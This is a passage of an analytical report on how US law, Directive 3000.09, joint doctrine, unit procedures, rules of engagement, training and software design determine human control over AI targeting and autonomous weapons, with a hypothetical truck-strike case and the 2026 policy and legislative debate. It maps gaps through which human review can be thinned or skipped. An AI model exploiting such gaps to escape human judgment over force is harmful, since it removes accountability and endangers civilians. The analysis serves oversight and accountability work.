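# How military doctrine, training and procedure decide how much control people have over AI in war

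## How a rule about human judgment reaches the person at the screen

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance data, find and rank possible targets, match targets with weapons and, in some weapons, choose and strike a target with no further action by an operator. Governments that field such systems, including the United States, promise in national documents that people will continue to exercise judgment over the use of force. Those people are often fairly junior analysts or operators at a screen. How much judgment they exercise depends on all the layers between them and the national promise, which include law, orders, manuals, local procedures, training and program code. Different people write these layers, which change at very different speeds.

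In US policy, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but does not itself release a weapon. These usages are far from universal. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) says that people routinely conflate even the narrower labels.

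### The layers of guidance

Doctrine is officially approved guidance on how a force fights. Commanders should follow it but may depart from it when they have reason to. Law and policy rank above it, with a large body of less visible material below.

| Layer | Who writes it | How binding it is | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, by treaty and custom | Binds everyone who plans or carries out an attack | Years to decades |
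| Policy directive: what the forces may develop, buy or use | The defence ministry | A standing order to the ministry and its forces | Years; in the US, yearly review since June 2026 |
| Joint doctrine: how the services fight together | The Joint Staff, with services and combatant commands voting | Commanders follow it unless circumstances are exceptional | 300 days for a revision, 100 for a limited change, weeks if urgent |
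| Service doctrine: how one service fights | Each service | Authoritative, but applied with judgment | Months to years |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs): how to do a task with given equipment | Mostly service schools and specialist centres | Techniques are optional; procedures are not | Weeks to months |
| Standard operating procedures (SOPs): a unit's own steps for a recurring task | The unit's staff, on the commander's authority | An order inside the unit | A day |
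| Rules of engagement: when, against whom and on whose approval to use force | Commanders and their lawyers, within political limits | An order for the operation | Hours to days |
| Training | Schools and units | Not a rule, but it shapes what people do under pressure | One course or exercise at a time |
| Software settings | Contractors, programme offices, unit administrators | The operator cannot use what the screen does not offer | One update |

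The day counts for joint doctrine come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025). The other times are rough estimates, and a force in a hurry can beat most of them.

Even the top levels of policy now change faster. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds every organisation in the department. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary asking what would offset the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. The 90 days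 ran out in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff have also softened their wording on how binding doctrine is. In an instruction archived in 2012, they called joint doctrine "authoritative guidance" that "will be followed" except in exceptional circumstances. By November 2020, they were calling it "official advice" that "should be followed", with the same exception (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2020). At least on paper, a commander now needs slightly less justification to depart from it.

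At the lower levels of doctrine, the distinction between techniques and procedures matters more than the titles of the manuals. The U.S. Army's doctrine primer of July 2019 counts tactics, techniques and procedures as part of doctrine, but separates techniques, which soldiers adapt to the situation, from procedures, which they complete the same way every time. A unit may therefore drop a human review that is written as a technique. According to the primer, local procedures that work also gain acceptance and end up in doctrine, and lower-level doctrine sometimes drives higher-level doctrine.

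### Following one target through the layers

In a hypothetical case, an American brigade runs software that searches drone video for military vehicles. At 2:10 a.m., the software draws a box around a truck beside a farm building and labels the truck an ammunition carrier, with a score of 87 out of 100. The analyst on shift can refer the truck for a strike or reject it.

The law of war applies whatever the software is. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* summarises the duties set out in the Pentagon's legal manual. Commanders must apply distinction (attack military objects, not civilian ones), proportionality (weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain) and feasible precautions, deciding in good faith on what they know at the time. So the brigade may not strike a truck it believes to be the farmer's. The law is less specific about how far the analyst must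 go to find out whose truck it is, because what is feasible depends on the time and sensors available to her, which depend on the other layers.

Directive 3000.09 adds almost nothing at this point because it governs weapon systems, and the software that found the truck is not one. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, calls this the chief gap in the existing rules, because target-nominating software has no public rules of its own unless someone builds it into a weapon. If the brigade had sent out a munition to hunt for trucks by itself, the directive would have applied. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) reported for the Pentagon's news service that operators of weapons under the directive must use them with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. Much of the policy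 layer therefore depends on other layers.

Joint doctrine sets out the targeting cycle, the sequence by which a force chooses, approves, strikes and assesses targets. It places a commander's decision before the strike, so someone has to decide whether to hit a target such as a truck, though that decision can take anywhere from four seconds to an hour.

Suppose next that the Army's manual for this software advises analysts to compare each box with a second sensor, and lists the comparison as a technique. The brigade is short of people at night, so its SOP lets the night shift skip the second look whenever the score is above 85. The commander signed that line and nobody outside the brigade has read it, but the analyst loses a check that every layer above had left open to her.

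The rules of engagement, by contrast, require a person to approve each strike and, this close to a house, reserve strike authority for the brigade commander. Rules roughly like these exist. DiNapoli recounts that in 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, told reporters that his field had no authority to take the human out of the loop. But if the brigade commander gets permission to delegate strike authority to a captain on the night shift, a person still approves every strike, but that person has less experience and a longer queue.

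Training and software also shape how much judgment the analyst exercises. If her course showed her two hundred correct boxes and no wrong ones, it made her more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when her own evidence should raise doubt. If approval takes one click while rejection takes a typed reason, and the raw video is two menus away, the designers have made approving easier than rejecting. Watson argues that formal authority can stay intact while algorithms determine which information is visible and which targets come first.

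A version of this problem arose without any AI in August 2017, when the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. In its first report, the Navy blamed the crew. US accident investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the ship was using, one station could take the steering from another without its agreement, and the sailors lost track of which station had it. DiNapoli uses the case to argue that focusing on the last human in a chain hides the role of the people who designed, tested and bought the system.

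This bottom layer may soon change even faster. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August 2026 and that it took effect eight days later. If AI-assisted coding shortens the time between updates, operators will more often work with a screen that differs from the one they trained on.

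### In the loop and on the loop

Officials usually describe human control by where a person stands in relation to the decision cycle, or loop. A human "in the loop" must approve each action, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop actions that the machine starts.

The labels have some practical meaning. A rule that keeps a human in the loop forbids a gun that fires without anyone's approval, and a change of label can reflect a plan to change who makes decisions. In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that some systems should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". He was describing a real transfer of decisions to machines for the sake of speed.

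The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" fail as a measure of control, though. DiNapoli's first objection is that which term applies depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The US Air Force's planned drone wingmen raise the same difficulty, since the pilot of the crewed aircraft would, in a former Air Force secretary's phrase, be "calling plays". Some people would put that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, regards a human who merely gives the initial order as out of it.

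The labels also set no standard for what the human does. The Army's C-RAM gun system detects, tracks and fires on incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator has very little time to authorise each engagement. A former operator described the job as pressing a button, near the limit of how fast people can react. That operator counts as in the loop, and so does someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. The analyst with the truck is also in the loop, whether she has forty minutes and three sensors or four seconds and a box.

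### Control on paper and control in practice

Control on paper is what written rules require, while control in practice is what people actually do to check, change or refuse a machine's proposal. An outsider can often read the rules, but has to look for the practice in four things that leave traces.

Time to decide is the easiest to observe, since most systems log when an alert appeared and when someone approved it. Independent information means evidence that did not pass through the software making the proposal. If the analyst sees the truck only in a frame where the software has already drawn a box around it, extra time gives her no independent evidence. Authority to refuse covers both the formal right to stop a strike and what happens to people who use it. If no one in a unit has refused for months, the software may be excellent, or the analysts may have learned that they suffer consequences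 for refusing. The skill to know when to refuse comes from having seen the software fail, in training or in use.

Having one part does not make up for lacking another. A colonel who has full authority but does not know how the software fails will approve its errors with confidence. The list also follows the academic debate fairly closely. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli cites, holds that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a trained, informed and accountable person has had enough time to deliberate.

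### Meaningful human control and its military rival

Asaro's demand is part of a larger effort to define how much human involvement is enough. The standard is usually called "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 put before a UN experts' meeting in 2014. States have never agreed on what it means. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws four common elements from earlier reviews: trained operators who get clear information, a way to intervene and time to use it, a well-tested and predictable system, and accountability from the system's design to its retirement.

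The argument for "meaningful human control" is that it sets a threshold, which labels such as "in the loop" do not, and that it can cover target-finding software as well as weapons. The main dispute is over whether people must be able to intervene. Three of the four best-known definitions require this; the fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, instead requires informed decisions, tested weapons and trained operators. DiNapoli thinks a strict duty to allow intervention is unrealistic, because by 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with some autonomy. The US government has repeatedly rejected the term, partly for the same reason. DiNapoli would keep the term but use a looser test: control is generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". This test fits existing practice well but may be too loose, since a military could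 argue that good design and testing had shaped the outcome and leave the operator with very little to do. The UN expert group has meanwhile moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Hepworth and colleagues, mostly at Australian universities, would replace control with "meaningful human command". They build it on mission command, the Western military practice in which a commander states the limits, the acceptable risk and the purpose, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A commander would delegate authority to a machine in the same way. The researchers argue on practical grounds that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy will jam, that it sacrifices the speed that made the machine worth having, and that armies already know how to hold a commander responsible for what he delegates.

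A fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues shows how much this approach depends on the limits a commander sets. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle and orders it to report back if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, the vehicle's message does not get through, and it goes ahead. The commander approves afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as what a good human subordinate would do, and for a rescue it probably is. After a strike on the wrong truck, however, the commander's approval would not help the people in it. They also accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not carry over to machines, and they list shared understanding and disciplined initiative as only partly applicable.

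The four parts of control need checking under either idea. A force that relies on control has to show that they are present at the operator's screen, while one that relies on command has to show that they are present earlier, when the commander sets the limits. The second force must also show that the machine keeps to those limits when the link is down.

Anyone judging a particular force therefore has to check what each layer lets the operator do and whether people follow it in practice. Forecasting how the force might change then depends on knowing who can change each layer and how soon. In the brigade with the truck, the night shift can skip the second look at a score of 85, and the commander could lower that threshold to 70 before the next shift by signing the change.

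## What the formal rules require and what they leave open

The American promise of human judgment rests mainly on the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose latest public version dates from 25 January 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) calls it the first major update since 2012, when Scharre led the group that drafted the original. Breaking Defense found that the new version runs to 24 pages, up from 15, and adds a flowchart, a set of ethical principles and an advisory working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) also saw no radical change and called the text an inadequate response to the risks.

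### The human-judgment clause

The central clause of the Pentagon's directive on weapon autonomy requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or specify how to divide the judgment between commander and operator. A commander who sends a munition to search an area for two hours may therefore exercise all of that judgment before launch.

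The clause imposes a duty on designers. An operator who approves every proposal without reading it does not breach the clause, as long as the weapon allowed her to review the proposals properly. Her use of the weapon falls under the separate duty of appropriate care.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive's rules and definitions do not use that phrase, and the text lays out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. Even an "operator-supervised" weapon only has to let the operator step in before damage becomes unacceptable.

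Other clauses set requirements that someone with access to the weapon could check. A weapon must finish an engagement within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or request operator input. The interface must show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. The safety standard is less specific. Designers must minimise failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but gives no figures itself.

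### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval from three senior officials both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The first review covers the design and the test plans. The second is the closest the directive comes to a test of control in practice, because the officials must verify that the interface, doctrine, TTPs and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment.

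Many weapons never reach those officials. The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, so long as they engage equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, with the same limit to equipment
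- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets. The directive does exclude mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator steers by hand, among other things. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include those systems in the directive.

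The Department of Defense requires its acquisition rules to call for a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. An inspector should ask for this record first. It is less clear which official makes the decision. Human Rights Watch asked for clarity on this, and the working group gives advice only when a service or agency requests it.

Two definitions narrow the review. "Fielding" means operational use, so a force can try out an autonomous weapon in exercises and experiments before the second approval. An approved weapon needs a fresh review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. A weapon whose software is updated every few weeks could therefore change a great deal without any single update seeming substantial, although the directive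 does require testing of changes made after the first operational tests.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, including the approvals and the list of things the three officials must verify. The human-judgment clause, the services' testing and training duties and their legal reviews still apply, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that the weapon meets these requirements. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to publish it.

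The public record does not show how often weapons go through the review. According to Human Rights Watch, a 2019 Congressional Research Service report stated that no weapon system was known to have done so, seven years after the first directive. A Pentagon official who was asked on 30 January 2023 whether that was still true declined to comment on individual weapons. If the review has gone unused, the services may have built nothing autonomous enough to need it, or programmes may have kept their weapons within the definition of semi-autonomous. In the second case, the definitions would matter more than the review.

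### Duties on training and doctrine

The directive requires the services to write doctrine and tactics, techniques and procedures for each weapon, and to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The services must also periodically review whether operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs must do the same for joint doctrine and training.

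Combatant commanders, who run operations, must then use these weapons in a manner consistent with the training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures for them. This makes lower-level guidance more binding than usual. Dropping a technique that is ordinarily optional may put the command in breach of a Pentagon directive if the technique is part of the approved way of using an autonomous weapon.

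However, the text does not specify how many hours of training an operator needs, how many system failures they should have seen, or how often the periodic review must take place. A service could comply by certifying an operator after either a week of drills on faulty targets or an afternoon of slide presentations.

### Three cases at the edge of the definitions

Suppose an operator picks out a tank on her screen and locks a small attack drone onto it. Jamming cuts the link, and the drone flies the last 800 metres by itself. It is semi-autonomous, because the definition allows a weapon to home in on a target so long as the operator kept the decision to select it. (Had she steered it by hand all the way in, it might have counted as a manually guided munition and escaped the directive entirely.)

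If the tank drives under some trees and the drone loses it, one software setting determines how the drone is classified. Its classification does not change if the software makes it break off, but if the software makes it look for the nearest similar vehicle, the drone is selecting a target. The whole system then needs senior approval, even if crews seldom switch that mode on, because the exemption is only for weapons with no autonomous mode.

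The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers weapons "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, so a drone that picks up the wrong tank after trees block its view is still semi-autonomous, even though nobody chose the tank it hits. For homing munitions that lock on after launch, the definition relies on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The weapon's legal class therefore depends partly on procedures that a service can rewrite in weeks.

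The same missile, running the same code, could be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on the operator's order. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and leave the missile to pick a ship within it. The directive rules out a general class or type of target. An order to attack "those four ships, seen north of the island at 0600" therefore makes the missile semi-autonomous, while "any destroyer of this type in the strait" makes it autonomous.

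The definition doesn't limit the size of a group or the age of the sighting. An hour after a sighting, ships travelling at 30 knots can be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of where they were seen, an area of about 2,800 square nautical miles. If the missile searches all of it for something that resembles the flotilla, the operator has done something closer to describing a target than selecting one. The rule on time and area applies here, but it depends on what the commander intended. A careful commander would limit the search to a few minutes and a small area, but the definition doesn't require this.

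Software that ranks targets for approval, like the brigade's truck-finder, falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. Yet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising selected targets among the functions it covers. The directive therefore requires testing, a readable interface and trained operators if the ranking function is built into a missile launcher, but not if it runs on a laptop in the command post, even though the analyst sees the same list. The boundary depends on the definition of "weapon system", which the directive leaves to the Pentagon's general dictionary.

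### Whether to cover the software

In the analysis mentioned earlier, CSIS argues that the directive should cover such software. The practical reason is that a ranked list influences decisions before anyone approves anything, since an analyst working through the top twenty trucks may never look at the rest. The number of attacks adds to the problem. According to NOTUS, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. AI may have had little to do with that error, but a person approving targets from a list would have difficulty catching one like it.

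Noah Tan, writing for Just Security, starts from the same disagreement over what "autonomous weapon" means and concludes that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than overhaul them. This caution is reasonable because much of the senior review concerns systems that fire weapons. A rule about breaking off an engagement hardly applies to a database query, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials cannot sensibly approve every new version of a targeting program.

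A middle course would apply the clauses on interfaces, training, testing and audit to software that nominates targets, but require senior review only for weapons. This would address most of what can go wrong when analysts use the software. Other rules may cover such software sooner. LawAI notes that the fiscal 2026 defence authorization law requires a standard framework for assessing AI models the Pentagon already uses, and this requirement is not limited to weapons.

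### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days. The update must promote "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and must fit the memorandum's general policy of faster adoption, diverse suppliers, reliable and controllable systems, and accountability at every level of command.

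These aims could support quite different texts. The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who dislikes senior review could call that review such a barrier. The memorandum also requires rigorous testing. It does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment" or order the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase. It does define "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which an operator can have without approving anything in advance.

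The deadline was 3 September, but no public sign of a new version of the directive had appeared by 2 December 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that day on plans for a new drone headquarters and did not mention a new version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the new version quietly. Lateness seems more likely, because the Pentagon briefed reporters when it reissued the directive in 2023, but it is worth checking the department's directives website before relying on the 2023 wording. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex and a separate policy on AI in national security systems within the same 90 days. That policy could cover target-ranking software whatever happens to the directive.

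Views in Washington on the update are mixed. NOTUS quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, as expecting any policy to be outdated within six months. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, says the drafters made it adaptable. He is fairly relaxed about changes because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions on force.

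### The fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly authorization act, through which Congress sets much of its defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add a second standard, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It would also put the directive's review process into law, so that a secretary could not remove it by reissuing the directive.

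The Senate text gives more detail than the directive about what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of target selection data and logic

A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The records and the repository are the most useful additions for outsiders judging how much control people have, because they would provide evidence of what happened as well as what the designers planned. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work under realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

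The draft largely follows a Democratic bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The draft would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, though not to help choose nuclear targets. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also forbid applying lethal force with AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS describes this limit as also covering the planning of attacks, in which case it would apply to decision-support software. Because the bill does not specify what the judgment would look like, as NOTUS observes, a system could have every feature on the list and still give its operator only four seconds to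 decide.

Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee had approved its own bill on 4 June. The House version would instead require updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's policy power. On this subject the Senate's check is much firmer, because an order to update policy leaves the wording to the Pentagon, and the president has already given that order.

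Neither text appears to have become law. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026), the last action on the Senate bill was on 23 July, when a motion to begin debate was withdrawn. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page links to floor amendments but not to a text agreed between the chambers. Vincent reports that in a memo of 30 November, Pentagon officials were still planning for the possibility that legislation on the new command would not pass.

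### Limits set by suppliers

A company that sells AI to a military can also limit its use by contract. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which leaves no room for a supplier's own prohibitions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that a federal court in California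 had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation, and that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. More broadly, the White House memorandum tells agencies to prevent companies from disabling or materially changing a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A supplier's limits are therefore a weak basis for forecasting what US forces will do. If "any lawful use" prevails, the remaining limits are those in law and in the military's own rules, which place few restrictions on target-ranking software.

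### Allied wording

American allies use similarly open-ended language but apply it to different things. The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in 2024 to put its 2022 AI policy into practice. NATO adopted principles of responsible use in 2021, and Australia described its approach in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

| | Standard for the human role | What it applies to | What it leaves open |
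|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | Design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Weapon systems | What level is appropriate |
| United Kingdom, 2022 policy and JSP 936 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets; clear human responsibility for all AI | AI across defence | What a given context requires |
| NATO, 2021 principles | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | AI applications generally | How each member turns the principles into orders |
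| Australia, 2019 paper | A layered system of control, from design through training to use | Weapons, including autonomous ones | How much control each layer must supply |

The British and NATO standards cover the brigade's truck-finding tool and the American directive does not, but their wording is no more precise. A British analyst with four seconds to decide would find it as hard as an American one to show from the text alone that this was too little time.

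### Whether vague wording is defensible

The usual defence of "appropriate" is that no single level of judgment fits every weapon. A ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, so a rule that required a minute's thought would make it fire too late. With a munition that searches for parked vehicles, there may be an hour to decide. Any fixed time would be too strict for the gun or too lax for the munition, and would probably be out of date before the next revision. This is a good argument, and it explains why even the Senate committee, which wanted tougher rules, kept the phrase.

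The objection to this standard is that outsiders cannot audit it. The Arms Control Association points out that the requirement has lacked a clear definition. An inspector has no figure against which to test a programme's claim that its operators have an appropriate level of judgment. The people deciding what is appropriate are also pushed mostly toward faster checks, because they can measure the speed they lose to a slower one.

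The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a national directive can use a general word as long as someone must specify in writing what it means for each weapon. The directive comes fairly close to requiring this for autonomous weapons that go through senior review, since officials must see a demonstration of the interface, procedures and training before fielding. They do not have to publish the result or state a minimum. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior demonstration and are subject only to the services' own testing and training duties. The directive does not apply even those duties to decision-support software, where analysts now do much of the approving.

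The vagueness therefore does the most harm in cases the review does not cover. A usable rule for the brigade's software might be one line in its approval papers requiring operators to spend at least 60 seconds on each target and check one sensor the software has not marked up. Those numbers might be wrong, and a commander might have good reason to depart from them, but an inspector could check the logs to see whether operators had met them.

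## How joint and service doctrine is written and approved

Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only ranks targets, so a written rule requiring an analyst to check such software would most likely appear in doctrine. Mid-ranking staff officers write and negotiate most doctrine, and the secretary of defense does not have to sign it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs normally signs only the first volume of the top publication, JP 1. The Joint Staff's director for joint force development, or a deputy, signs nearly all the rest of joint doctrine.

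### From proposal to signature

A new joint publication starts with a proposal. A service, a combatant command or a Joint Staff directorate explains what existing doctrine fails to cover, and a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank endorses the proposal. The Joint Staff's doctrine division then carries out what the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) called a "front-end analysis". The analyst had to ask whether the subject was joint doctrine, whether a gap existed and whether forces already had the capabilities in question.

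The manual the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in November 2025 no longer uses the name but still ties joint doctrine to "extant capabilities". A command that expects new targeting software in two years would therefore struggle to get doctrine for it approved today, although writers may now discuss likely changes in a separate chapter on the future. Services and commands vote on proposals at a planning conference, usually held twice a year, and the director for joint force development decides.

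Most projects revise an existing publication. The doctrine division and the main writers first assess the old text against exercises, lessons from operations and newer doctrine. The revision then follows the same schedule as a new publication. A programme directive sets the scope, outline and deadlines, and names the lead agent, which is the service, command or part of the Joint Staff that will write the text.

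| Step | Who does it | Nominal time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and analysis, for a new publication | Proposing organisation, then the doctrine division | Depends on the next conference |
| Assessment, for an existing publication | Doctrine division, Joint Staff sponsor, lead agent | No fixed length |
| Programme directive | Doctrine division, with comments from services and commands | 28 days for comments, 10 working days to settle them, then a meeting |
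| Draft | Lead agent, with the sponsor and technical experts | 90 days |
| Comments, adjudication and working group | Services and commands, then the sponsor, then everyone together | 120 days, of which 60 are for comments |
| Signature copy | Doctrine division's editors | Whatever is left of the 300 days |
| Legal review, approval and signature | The chairman's lawyers, the sponsoring director, the signing officer | No separate limit |

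In 2020 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed 20 months for a new publication, not counting the time needed to prepare the signature copy. The current schedule is nominally about half as long.

The time it takes to revise a publication does not include the wait before revision starts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page dates the first volume of JP 1 to 27 August 2023 and the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms to December 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists four publications under revision, all dating from 2023, including the one on fighting enemy aircraft and missiles. An inspector can expect a typical publication to be two or three years older than the operator's software.

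### Who settles the wording

During the 60-day comment period, each organisation sends in one combined set and labels every comment. A "critical" comment means the organisation will withhold its agreement unless the writers deal with the problem. It needs a memo from a general, an admiral or a civilian equivalent, and without one, staff downgrade it to "major". The two lower labels are "substantive", for text that seems wrong or confusing, and "administrative", for spelling and the like. An adjudicator, usually from the sponsor's office, proposes to accept, modify or reject each comment.

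A working group then goes through the critical and major comments, but discusses substantive comments only if a member asks. A colonel who thinks a sentence on human review is too weak can therefore have her comment rejected without discussion because she labeled it substantive rather than major.

The group mostly works by consensus, though any voting member can call for a vote. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, voting members who miss a meeting count as agreeing unless they have responded in writing. Since November 2025, those who attend no longer need to be colonels or civilians of equal grade. Combat support agencies, such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, can join the discussion but normally cannot vote. A member who loses a vote can appeal to a general on the Joint Staff and ultimately to the Joint Chiefs, though few are likely to take a dispute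 over a single verb that far.

The accepted grounds for a critical comment include a possible breach of the law of war, a conflict with Pentagon policy, and text that might contribute to "unacceptable employment of military forces". An officer can cite Directive 3000.09 to defend a human check on an autonomous weapon, but not on target-ranking software. For that software, she would have to argue from the law of war or the danger of mistakes, which is harder to do in a comment box.

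### Small edits that change the human role

The Joint Staff's model programme directive tells writers to minimise "directive terms such as must, shall, and will". Anyone who wants doctrine to require a human check therefore has to argue against this guidance, and the likely compromise is to write that a human "should" check.

A glossary change can have effects beyond its own publication, because definitions approved in a joint publication go into the Pentagon's dictionary. An edit to the dictionary's entry for "weapon system" could bring target-ranking software under Directive 3000.09 or exclude other software from it. A new definition can also change the meaning of sentences that nobody has edited. If a glossary defined target validation as "confirmation by a person" and a revision cut "by a person", software could validate targets wherever the term appeared. The sponsor has to list changed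 terms in the summary of changes at the front of a publication, so those pages are the best place to start reading.

Figures get less attention than text, and staff officers copy them into briefing slides. If the text places an analyst's review between the software's list and the commander's approval, but the flow chart skips from the list to the approval, officers who learn the process from the slide will learn it without the review.

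Writers put restricted and classified material in appendices where they can. If they move a minimum review time into a restricted appendix, it remains in force, but outsiders can no longer read it. A limited 100-day change is enough to add or remove an appendix. After a purely administrative correction, the cover keeps its old date and gets no change number. The rules forbid using these corrections to alter substance, but outsiders can check this only by keeping old copies and comparing them.

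The softer description of joint doctrine as "official advice" also took effect without a new policy directive. According to a notice on the Joint Chiefs of Staff library page, the director for joint force development introduced it from 1 January 2019. The sample foreword in the 2025 manual, which carries the current chairman's name, still calls doctrine "authoritative guidance".

### An invented sentence in three rounds of comments

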